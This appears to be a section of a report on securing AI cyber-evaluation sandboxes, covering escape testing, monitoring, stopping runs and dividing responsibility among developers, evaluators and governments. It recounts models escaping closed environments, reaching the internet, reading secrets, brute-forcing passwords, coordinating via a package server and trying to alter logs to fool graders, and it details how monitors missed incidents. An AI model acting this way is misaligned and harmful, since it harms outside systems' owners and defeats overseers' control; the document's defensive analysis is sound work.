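### Letting the model try the boundary

A pre-run script tests only the routes its author thought of. Such a script could have shown that OpenAI's package server had an internet connection, but not that unknown flaws would let a model misuse it.

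Anthropic asks partners to have the model they are about to test look for flaws in the test environment first. The model starts with a static analysis, reading the configuration without trying anything. The testers then tell it to try to escape, under close human supervision, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so a successful escape leads only to another closed environment.

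Testers should check the environment with the model they plan to evaluate, because an older one may lack the skill to find a flaw that the new one will find halfway through the suite. People still have to do much of the checking. In a short exercise with frontier models, UK AISI found misconfigurations in its own cloud infrastructure, but the most conclusive results came from methods that took more human effort, such as building a dedicated test or guiding the model as it worked.

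A model may fail to escape because it barely tried. Evaluators can check its effort by planting a known weakness that leads only into the second sandbox. If the model misses a fairly easy one, its failure to find others is poor evidence that the boundary is sound.

After the exercise, testers should destroy the environment and anything the model wrote in it, so that later runs can't find notes on a successful escape.

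Anthropic wants partners to do this testing at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. Long testing is hard to fit into the two or three days that Irregular usually gets. Testers could do most of the work in advance with the previous model, but they would still need some time with the new one, which is more likely to find a way out of the environment.

### Checking that every task can be solved

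Checking for broken tasks is as important as checking the network, because models often look outside the task when they can't find a solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has solved 198 of them in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 are 22% of the total, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

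This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour, since some of the 198 may just be very hard. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Impossible tasks tend to produce long, fruitless searches, so the effect of impossibility is hard to separate from the effect of working time.

Closing the network can make a task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get internet access through the package server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, and it left a note on the server asking others to upload it.

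Anthropic saw something similar in training when flaws in some computer-use tasks made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts' passwords. During a pause that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training mix for problems that included broken tasks. If the example suite had problems at the same rate, at least four of its 40 tasks would need repair.

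UK AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route works. Running a known solution inside the closed environment is a good start, but testers also need to check it against the limits of a real run:

- The solution should use only the tools, permissions and information that the model will have. It should also finish well within the time limit. If a script that already knows the answer needs three hours, a four-hour limit leaves a model little room for mistakes.
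- The scorer should accept the flag that the solution retrieves.
- The target should stay up for the longest run allowed. The internal research model's target shut down partway through its run.
- The harness should restart the target or end the run if the model breaks it. The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's.
- The command for giving up should work.

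A task that no model has solved should stay if a person has solved it under the same conditions, because it could show that a new model is more capable than its predecessors.

When a task has no known solution, such as finding an undiscovered flaw, testers can give the model a permitted way to stop. The internal research model always used such an exit soon after its target disappeared. But when Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time. The exit may lower scores if models stop too early, but testers can measure this by counting how often a model uses it on tasks with known solutions.

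### Names that belong to someone else

Even a solvable task can direct a model to a stranger's system if an invented name matches a real domain. Irregular now says testers should check for such overlaps before each run, because people constantly create new domains.

Checking only for exact matches isn't enough, because in one of Irregular's tests a model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials there. A program could generate 20 likely name variants for each of 40 fictional companies and look up all 800 in domain registration records, which are more reliable than a web search because a search can easily miss a little-known site.

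An unused name can be just as dangerous if anyone can claim it. A search for clashes would have missed the unregistered package name that Mythos 5 claimed. Testers should list every invented domain, package and account name in a task, then either register each one or replace it with one that nobody can register.

### Wording the prompt

Anthropic's advice to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") matters most when someone has left the network open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" is then false, and a model that believes it may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation. The instruction still applies when the network is open, so a model that reaches the same website has a reason to stop.

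A prompt for the example suite could set the boundary like this:

> You may attack only the machine named "target" on the internal network. You should not access the internet or any other system. If you find that you can reach either, stop and report it.

In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Its later experiments suggest this was too optimistic for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model near the points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% when one turn separated the reminder from the action and 40% when three turns did.

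An opening prompt could therefore lose much of its effect over a run of more than 1,000 actions. It might still work better than one would expect from these figures, because the model in the experiment was already pursuing a harmful plan when it read the reminder. The harness can also repeat the boundary every few turns, which adds little overhead. All models in a comparison should get the same reminders, because the reminders could make some models too cautious about attacks that the task permits.

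OpenAI's preliminary experiments with ExploitGym were more encouraging. Its models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the harness from one of its products along with that product's standing instructions, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. But OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

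### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model tries to escape *n* times and never succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the escape rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance.

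With 300 clean attempts, the bound is 1%. "Below 1%" may sound reassuring, but 1% of the example suite's 2,000 runs is 20 escapes.

| Clean attempts | Escape rate they support | Average escapes in 2,000 runs at that rate | Cost at $50 per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Below 6% | 120 | $2,500 |
| 300 | Below 1% | 20 | $15,000 |
| 2,000 | Below 0.15% | 3 | $100,000 |
| 70,500 | Below 1 in 23,500 | 0.09 | $3.5 million |

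The last row uses the rate of affected runs in Anthropic's July review. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 35 times as many attempts as the suite has runs, or almost four months at four hours per attempt with 100 running at once. A test of 300 attempts would be nearly useless for this purpose, because an environment with an escape rate of 1 in 23,500 would pass it about 99% of the time.

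The formula doesn't apply to the connection script, because the firewall will normally respond to the same blocked request in the same way each time, so 300 repeats aren't 300 independent attempts. Attempts by a model vary more, but they still have to resemble real runs. Models in Irregular's tests usually left the simulation late in a run, so 300 attempts of 20 turns each would reveal little about the risk of a late escape. The testers also have to notice every escape. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

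An overall bound can also hide a fault in one task. Spreading 300 attempts across the example suite gives each task only seven or eight. If one task has a fault that leads to an escape in 4% of attempts, eight attempts would miss it about 72% of the time. Lowering the bound to 4% for each task would take 75 attempts per task, or 3,000 in total.

Testers can therefore certify only fairly narrow claims. They can confirm that the listed kinds of connection reached nothing outside on a particular day, that the same script detected leaks in an open copy of the environment, and that a task has a working solution. They can't certify from any number of clean attempts that the environment has no unknown flaws, or that a more capable model would also fail to escape. A single escape proves that the boundary can fail. Once the testers have repaired it, they have to restart their count of clean attempts,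 because the earlier ones took place in a different environment.

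## Monitoring runs and stopping them

Even a carefully checked environment may have a flaw nobody has found, so testers also need to watch runs as they happen. Monitoring is a poor replacement for a closed network because it may reveal an attack only after it has harmed an outsider. It is mainly useful because someone can then stop a run within minutes, before it does more damage.

### Why a closed network is easier to monitor

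In the example suite, the sandbox has no reason to connect to anything outside the test. If the firewall logs a completed connection to an outside address, something has failed. A simple rule can detect this, and the person on duty doesn't have to work out what the model was trying to do before acting.

Refused connections are less worrying, because models routinely try to download software and a refusal shows that the block is working. Testers should record these attempts and look into unusual bursts, but treating every attempt as an emergency would stop many harmless runs.

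On an open network, completed connections are normal, so a person or a program has to judge each one. This was hard in UK AISI's July test because agents could use GitHub both to download tools and to submit malicious code. Data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor triggered UK AISI's alert, and staff discovered the malicious code only when they reviewed the agent's activity. In a closed range, the first completed connection to GitHub would have been enough to raise the alarm.

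### Signals and first responses

Network logs miss anything that happens inside the test environment, so testers need other signals too.

| Signal | Possible harmless cause | Sensible first response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A completed connection to an outside address | A tester's own network check is still running | Halt the suite |
| A burst of refused connections | The model keeps trying to download a missing tool | Pause the run and read the transcript |
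| Use of a planted credential | A routine security scan found it | Halt the suite and revoke any real keys on the same machine |
| A command aimed at a system outside the task's scope | The task describes its scope badly | Block the command and end the run |
| A new administrator account | Routine maintenance | Halt the suite unless staff can confirm the change |

A planted credential is a fake key that opens nothing and alerts the testers if anyone tries it. In capture-the-flag tasks, models are supposed to look for passwords, so the fake key belongs somewhere that no run should be able to read, such as the host's own files. If each machine has a different key, the alert also shows which machine the key leaked from. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, along with sensors on host machines and closer monitoring of accounts and permissions.

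A monitor that reads commands needs information about the task's scope, since an attack on the permitted target can look like an attack on someone else's system. Anthropic asks its partners to give the monitor this information and have it follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity throughout the run.

Monitoring the whole run matters because steps that look harmless individually can add up to an attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews the full sequence of steps and can pause the session and alert the user.

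The records have to be kept where the model can't access them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs so that automated graders wouldn't notice cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors read. The monitoring system's credentials need similar protection, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

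### What each response costs

Blocking a single command costs almost nothing if the alarm is false, but the model can keep trying. Ending a run in the example suite wastes up to $50 of model calls. Halting the suite can waste up to $5,000, because all 100 active runs may have to start again, so ten false halts could use up half the suite's $100,000 budget. Testers should therefore reserve automatic halts for signals that are rarely wrong, such as a completed outside connection.

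Stopping the model doesn't stop the programs it has already started. If testers revoke the key for the model API, the model can't choose any new actions, but a script it launched an hour earlier may still be scanning someone's network. It is better to cut the network first, then freeze the machines and revoke the keys. Freezing a machine also preserves evidence that deleting it would destroy. Testers need to deal separately with anything the model has left on outside services, because they can't switch off other people's systems.

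Large organisations may not know where all the relevant runs are. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the Hugging Face break-in. But they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of workload.

### How quickly organisations noticed and responded

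| Organisation | Activity | First alert or discovery | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Began on 25 July | 28 July | Ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour |
| OpenAI, June | Agents gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June | 27 June | Let the evaluation continue; took the server offline on 5 July |
| OpenAI, July | Agents got back on the internet on 8 July | 19 July | Began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert |
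| Anthropic, three incidents | The earliest was about three months before the review | 23–24 July, by reviewing transcripts | The runs had already ended |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August, by reviewing transcripts | The run had already ended |

UK AISI's team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and staff also disabled internal access to the most capable models. However, the alert came late, from the institute's general security monitoring. UK AISI acknowledges that a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

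OpenAI's June alert is the more troubling case because detection worked, and staff then made mistakes that a better detector would not have prevented. A security tool detected a sweep of the internal network, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, responders removed the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp how significant the agents' messages were.

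The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in between. Agents had read the 956 secrets by 14:43 and gained control of a host machine at 15:59. If responders had paused ExploitGym within 30 minutes of the alert, they would probably have prevented both. But they had not yet linked the alert to ExploitGym, so pausing it that quickly would have meant pausing many unrelated workloads too.

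All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a weekend, and UK AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on a Saturday. Neither organisation blames staffing, and four dates prove little. Still, the example suite takes 80 hours, so it can't finish within a working week unless someone monitors it overnight.

Anthropic had no comparable alert to act on. It says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a sample easily misses rare events. If staff had read a random tenth of the 141,006 transcripts, they would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six affected runs, and they would still have had to recognise the problem.

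### Who can stop a run

The person who receives an alert should be able to stop the suite alone, without permission from the team that wants the results. Stopping it unnecessarily costs at most a few thousand dollars in the example suite, while wrongly letting it continue can harm a stranger. At OpenAI, a wrong decision to continue gave agents another eight days on the compromised server. Restarting deserves more caution, so testers could require both the test team and someone in security to agree.

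OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof that applied in June. Its system pages the safety, security and research teams about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Paging three teams makes it more likely that somebody answers, but each may assume that another is dealing with the alarm. The duty rota should name one person who decides, and a deputy. The software should also have a rule for what to do when neither responds. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't answer within a short period. For the example suite, the harness could pause every run after ten minutes without an answer. This would occasionally waste a night's work, but that is acceptable when dangerous tests run while people sleep.

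Testers can practise by using a planted credential themselves and timing how long it takes until every run has stopped. Unannounced drills at night are unpleasant, but they check that the phone numbers and permissions work, as well as the monitor.

### Alerting within minutes or blocking in advance

OpenAI's new monitor works in stages to limit its cost. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which review the model's available reasoning, its tool actions and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity.

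OpenAI's estimated overhead of roughly 20% would add as much as $20,000 to the example suite's $100,000 budget if price rises in proportion to computing use. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI warns that the cost varies substantially between workloads. Network rules are far cheaper, and a closed environment makes them more useful, but they can't detect an attack that stays within permitted connections.

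Allowing 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for a decision is too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials with other runs 29 minutes after uploading the file that exposed them. A pause after an hour would have come too late to stop the sharing, but it could have prevented most of the following two days of intrusion.

Anthropic's system can act sooner. Its classifier looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, without waiting for a human to respond. It also ends the task and alerts a human.

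The drawback is that every tool call has to wait for the check. At two seconds each, 500 calls would add about 17 minutes to a four-hour run, or 7%. False alarms also become more disruptive, because the classifier ends the task before anyone has reviewed its decision. It makes sense to combine automatic blocking for clear violations with slower review for patterns that only become obvious over many steps.

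### Testing monitors on past incidents

Both companies have checked whether their monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are encouraging, but a page helps only if someone acts on it, and the June alert also came long before the break-in.

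Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. It also tested systems designed for other purposes:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode, which checks actions in Claude Code | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
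| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts later | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged |

The cyber classifiers look excellent in this test, but a monitor that flagged every run would also catch every incident. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in cyber evaluations because they flag so much legitimate work. Auto mode has a similar problem, and it did badly on the internal research model, possibly because it is instructed to leave intended capture-the-flag activity alone.

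The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most worrying result, because that was the incident Anthropic considered most misaligned. The monitor read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the reasoning led it to treat the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

Removing the model's reasoning from a transcript can also make the monitor miss an incident. The monitor flagged the internal research model's transcript only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions and results. Testers therefore need one check that includes the model's reasoning and another that doesn't. Anthropic has started running an additional offline classifier aimed at incidents like these and plans to make the original monitor more robust.

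Retrospective tests also tend to overstate how well monitors work, since developers already know what they are looking for. And three incidents is a very small sample. A monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

### The false-alarm problem

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs would raise about 10 false alarms in the example suite's 2,000 runs. In its July review, Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006. At that rate, a real event would occur about once every 12 suites on average. Even if the monitor caught every real event, only about 1 alarm in 120 would be real.

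Reviewing ten alarms for 30 minutes each takes five hours, which is manageable. The greater danger is that reviewers get used to dismissing alarms, because someone who has seen a hundred false ones has good reason to expect the next to be false too.

The false-positive rate could easily be higher than 0.5%. If a run has 1,000 actions and the monitor judges each one separately, it can wrongly flag only about 1 action in 200,000 to keep false positives to 0.5% of runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor had a much lower alert rate on internal coding. Across tens of millions of sessions in five months, it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by deliberate testing, and none at the highest severity. But capture-the-flag runs are supposed to look like attacks, which ordinary coding rarely does.

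The estimate of real events is just as uncertain. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's review covered several test suites, including Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench, so the average may not fit any particular suite. Tests on a properly closed network should also produce fewer harmful events than tests in the environments reviewed.

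With an aggressive model on an open network, most alarms can instead be real. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, the suite would contain about 419 real events and 8 false alarms, so about 98% of alarms would be real. A team that has learned to ignore alarms in one test could make a serious mistake by ignoring them in the next.

False alarms can distort the scores too. Monitors may be most likely to flag the runs in which the model tries the most inventive attacks. If all ten false alarms occurred in runs of one task and ended runs that would have succeeded, the measured success rate for that task would drop by 20 percentage points. Pausing a run and resuming it after review avoids most of this loss, provided the target machine keeps running.

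A second monitor can reduce false alarms without discarding the first one's warnings. Suppose two monitors each flag 0.5% of harmless runs and catch 90% of real events, and their mistakes are independent. In a suite of 2,000 harmless runs, requiring both monitors to flag a run would produce an average of 0.05 false alarms but catch only 81% of real events. Requiring either one would catch 99%, with about 20 false alarms. Testers could halt the suite automatically when both monitors flag a run and have a person review the run when only one does. In practice, the mistakes won't be fully independent, because both monitors may flag the same strange but harmless hacking run.

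If the network log shows that a closed sandbox completed a connection to the internet, the testers should halt the suite, even if both monitors classify the run as harmless.

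## Dividing responsibility between developers, outside evaluators and governments

Deciding to halt an evaluation suite is easiest when one organisation supplies the model, builds the environment and owns the machines. Outside evaluations often split these jobs among a developer that provides the model through its API, an evaluator that builds the test, and a cloud company that hosts it.

The developer, the cloud company and the evaluator each see a different part of an evaluation run. The developer receives the text that passes through its API, but not the firewall's logs. The cloud company can see the traffic, but it doesn't know that the sandbox should be closed. The evaluator can see nearly everything, but it may believe that the developer wanted the connection open.

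### How responsibility gets lost

Irregular controlled the network in its tests and Anthropic had the transcripts, so either company could have found the open connection months earlier. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each challenge's setup and assumptions and writing them down, which suggests that the old process left some of these details unclear.

Sharing responsibility for a check can make it less reliable. Suppose an organisation that knows it is solely responsible finds an open internet connection 90% of the time. If two organisations share the job and each relies on the other, each might find it only 60% of the time. Assuming their mistakes are independent, both would miss it 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the single organisation. If both checked as carefully as they would alone, both would miss it only 1% of the time.

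A contract should therefore give each duty one owner and name someone else to check the owner's work. This is a reasonable division when the evaluator builds the environment:

| Duty | Owner | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | Evaluator | The developer sees the results of the connection tests before it switches on model access |
| Credentials | Evaluator, which keeps the full list; each issuer revokes its own | The developer confirms the limits and expiry of its API keys |
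| Scope | Evaluator | The developer reads the part of the prompt that sets the boundary |
| Approval of exceptions | An approver at the evaluator, outside the test team | The developer can object before the route opens; an auditor reviews decisions later |
| Monitoring | Evaluator, which can freeze the machines | The developer watches its API and can cut off the model |
| Notice to people harmed | Evaluator | The developer sends the notice if the evaluator misses the deadline |

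The outside evaluator has most of these responsibilities because it can act on the machines directly, while the developer can only cut off access to the model. A developer that supplies the environment should also be responsible for isolating it.

The cloud company isn't responsible for any of the duties in the table. It has to make sure its firewall enforces the rules it receives, but it can't judge whether those rules are right for a test it knows nothing about.

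### What the organisations have agreed so far

Anthropic has the most specific arrangement. It asked its partners to commit to the August practices on isolation, checks, scope and monitoring, and resumed outside cyber evaluations with those practices in place.

The practices leave several duties unassigned. A monitor has to alert "a human" when a run goes out of scope, but Anthropic doesn't specify which organisation that person works for. The practices cover no credentials except the keys for Anthropic's own API. Anthropic doesn't require partners to notify people harmed by a test, and it doesn't arrange for anyone outside to check that partners comply.

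OpenAI's list of topics is more complete than Anthropic's, but OpenAI has only announced a review of them, whereas Anthropic has already set out what partners should do. The review, announced on 4 August, covers how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers isolation, credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and how partners report incidents.

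OpenAI has since published principles for third-party assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which links to them, describes a September commitment by leading developers to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. These embedded evaluators could work in the developer's own environment, which would make the developer responsible for isolation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models itself, welcomes the plan but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

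Irregular plans a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI has agreed to take part. Irregular knows this work well but has a commercial interest in standards that suit its business, so evaluators with other business models should help write the standards.

By 1 October, UK AISI had completed only the first phase of its security work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Later that month, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute considers most urgent for developers. These are voluntary, though the institute hopes the work could later inform formal technical standards. A voluntary document is quicker to update than a law, but a developer under pressure to release a model can ignore it.

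### Who should approve internet access?

Anthropic wants to decide jointly with outside evaluators whether a test of a pre-release model can have internet access. This is sensible for safety, because the developer knows how the model behaved in tests the evaluator has never seen and may also have the best monitor for that model.

The developer has an interest in the result of the evaluation. If an offline test understates what a model can do, refusing internet access keeps the score low and makes weak safeguards easier to justify. Even honest staff may be more easily convinced that a live test is too risky when a low score would help them meet a release date.

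A developer that reviews an evaluator's requests for internet access can learn too much about the test. A good request names the task, the destinations and the alternatives the evaluator tried, and the developer could use these details to train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' privacy, including the secrecy of test questions. The evaluator could leave the task out of the request, because the developer can usually judge the danger from the destinations, the permitted actions and the monitoring plan.

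Evaluators have little bargaining power if they disagree with a developer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Small private evaluators are in an even weaker position. Despite this dependence, UK AISI has published unwelcome results. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

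The evaluator could let its own board decide on access requests, which keeps the test private and avoids waiting for another company. The July incident is a good argument against relying on the board alone, because UK AISI itself had decided that open internet access was acceptable and didn't revisit the decision soon enough. A commercial evaluator has another reason to approve requests if its customer expects results within three days.

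An outside auditor has less stake in a particular score than a developer does, and can compare practices across several companies. If one auditor had inspected Irregular's environments on behalf of all four developers, it might have found the fault that affected them all. But an auditor that visits once a year can't decide on an access request that needs an answer within two days.

Auditors also need sensitive information to do a good job. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that, for audits within AI companies, access to technical information improves the audit but increases the security risk. Using the company's own staff for some or all of the work exposes less information than hiring an outside firm, but makes independence harder to defend. The same trade-offs apply to audits of evaluators, and an auditor that holds details of every major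 test environment would be an attractive target for hackers.

An outside reviewer is not automatically independent of the industry. Anthropic and UK AISI both asked METR to review their incidents. METR is a good choice technically, but it also tests developers' models and has used free credits from at least one developer. A reviewer should disclose such support and preferably not depend on the company it is reviewing.

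The evaluator's board should probably decide whether to allow access, and the developer should be able to block it for a stated safety reason. The developer should have a deadline to respond, such as one working day, and the auditor should review a sample of decisions afterwards. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should publish the refusal with the offline score, so that readers know what the test couldn't measure.

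Requiring both organisations to agree stops more dangerous requests, but also more reasonable ones. Suppose each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10% of reasonable ones, and their mistakes are independent. Only 1% of dangerous requests would be approved, but 19% of reasonable ones would be refused. Auditors should therefore check refusals as well as approvals. If a developer blocks most requests that could raise its model's score and few of the others, auditors should look more closely at its safety reasons.

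### What small evaluators can afford

Outside evaluators were already struggling before the new practices began. In July, some testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Larger tests were also becoming too expensive to run, and researchers often shared one API connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

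New safety checks use some of the time and model access available for the evaluation. The example suite of 2,000 runs takes 80 hours with 100 runs at a time, so only 1,800 runs fit in a 72-hour window. If the evaluator first makes 300 escape attempts of four hours each, these take 12 hours and leave 60, enough for 1,500 runs. Each task would then get about 37 attempts instead of 45.

The escape attempts could cost up to $15,000, and monitoring at OpenAI's estimated overhead could add about $20,000 to a suite that costs $100,000. These costs grow with the amount of testing, but the cost of a secure environment and the staff to watch it does not. If that fixed cost were $200,000 a year, an evaluator that runs 40 suites a year would spend $5,000 per suite on it, while one that runs two would spend $100,000 per suite.

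Such costs could drive out small evaluators and leave developers dependent on a few large ones. This would harm safety as well as independence, because one faulty environment would affect more developers, as Irregular's did.

A cheaper option is for governments and developers to share the expensive parts of evaluation. UK AISI has released its Inspect framework and, since June, other parts of the software behind its evaluations. Developers could pay for the extra model use and give evaluators access early enough to finish the checks. They could also lend small evaluators a secure environment, but the evaluators would then need a way to keep their test questions private from the developer.

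Small evaluators should still have to follow the isolation rules, because a model that copies a stranger's database does the same harm whatever the evaluator's size. An evaluator that can't afford to run a dangerous test safely should use another organization's environment or leave the test to one that can.

### Telling partners and people harmed

The organisations usually published their accounts within about a week of discovering an incident, but some of the incidents were months old by then.

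| Incident | Discovery | Known notices | Public account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude in Irregular's environments, first three incidents | 23–24 July | Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the end of July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environments | Irregular gives no date | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| UK AISI's cyber range test | 28 July | UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and GitHub before publishing | 4 August |

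UK AISI notified OpenAI six days after its discovery, which seems slow, although the institute needed time to review 122 runs and work out which models had done what. It could have sent a short warning first, because OpenAI had other outside tests to worry about and a partner can pause a test before it knows all the details.

Notices between partners can also protect people who haven't been harmed yet. Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July, including the one involving Mythos 5. UK AISI's agents, most of them running on Mythos 5, began their unsanctioned actions the next day. A warning to everyone testing Mythos 5 would have given the institute a reason to close its network before the harm began. The institute might still have left it open, as it did after OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. But testers would find it harder to dismiss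 a warning about the model they were using than news about another company's model.

UK AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users that the institute's agents had contacted. This was practical because GitHub could reach people whom the institute might have known only by username. Irregular also says it made sure affected parties were notified, but gives no dates. It waited to publish its account until after its customers' disclosures. That is reasonable for a public report, but an evaluator should warn victims privately without waiting for its customers to go public.

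A notification duty needs to specify who sends the notice, when the clock starts, what the notice contains and what happens if nobody can find the victim. A contract could put it like this:

If a run may have affected a system outside the test, the evaluator must tell the developer within 24 hours of noticing. It must also tell the system's owner within 24 hours of confirming the effect. The notice must give the times, addresses and accounts involved, any data or credentials taken, anything the model left behind, and a person to contact. If the evaluator can't reach the owner, it must ask the hosting company or the national cyber security agency to pass on the notice. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the developer must send the notice.

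The first deadline starts on suspicion because a false alarm to a partner does little harm. The second starts only on confirmation because a company that receives a mistaken warning may shut down its website to investigate.

A deadline that starts at discovery does not make discovery faster. A 24-hour deadline for Anthropic's January incident would have started in August, when the incident was discovered. The contract should therefore also require someone to review every transcript within a fixed time, such as a week after the run.

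Victims will often want the transcript too, since it shows what the model did in their systems. But a transcript can contain secret test questions, the developer's confidential information and other victims' data. Irregular recommends setting up a framework in advance for sharing such evidence. It should give victims the relevant commands and results quickly, even if the companies are still arguing about the rest.

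When models from several developers attack the same site, as happened with the clashing domain, the evaluator should send one notice that covers them all. Otherwise each developer may assume another has already told the site's owner.

### Which official rules apply

No official rule clearly covers all of these duties. The closest is *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published on 12 November 2026. It covers tests that reduce a model's safeguards or give it tools, credentials or network access. It recommends short-lived credentials, tested shutdown procedures and incident planning, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The guidance is advisory, so an evaluator can ignore it without breaking a law.

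In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

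The six companies include all four companies whose models got out of Irregular's environments, but not Irregular itself. An auditor who examined only a developer's own systems would have missed Irregular's open network. The standards would be much more useful if they also made developers responsible for checking their outside evaluators, but it is unclear whether they will, because they have not been published yet.

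California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. As passed in 2025, the law defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a test in which a model copied a company's database would probably not qualify. The law also doesn't require the developer to tell that company. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state, so how California treats such cases matters to evaluators elsewhere.

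The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, protect their models and report serious incidents to the authorities. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a simulated test counts as real-world testing if someone accidentally leaves internet access on. Article 55 applies to the model's provider, so it gives outside evaluators no duties. It also doesn't require anyone to notify the victim.

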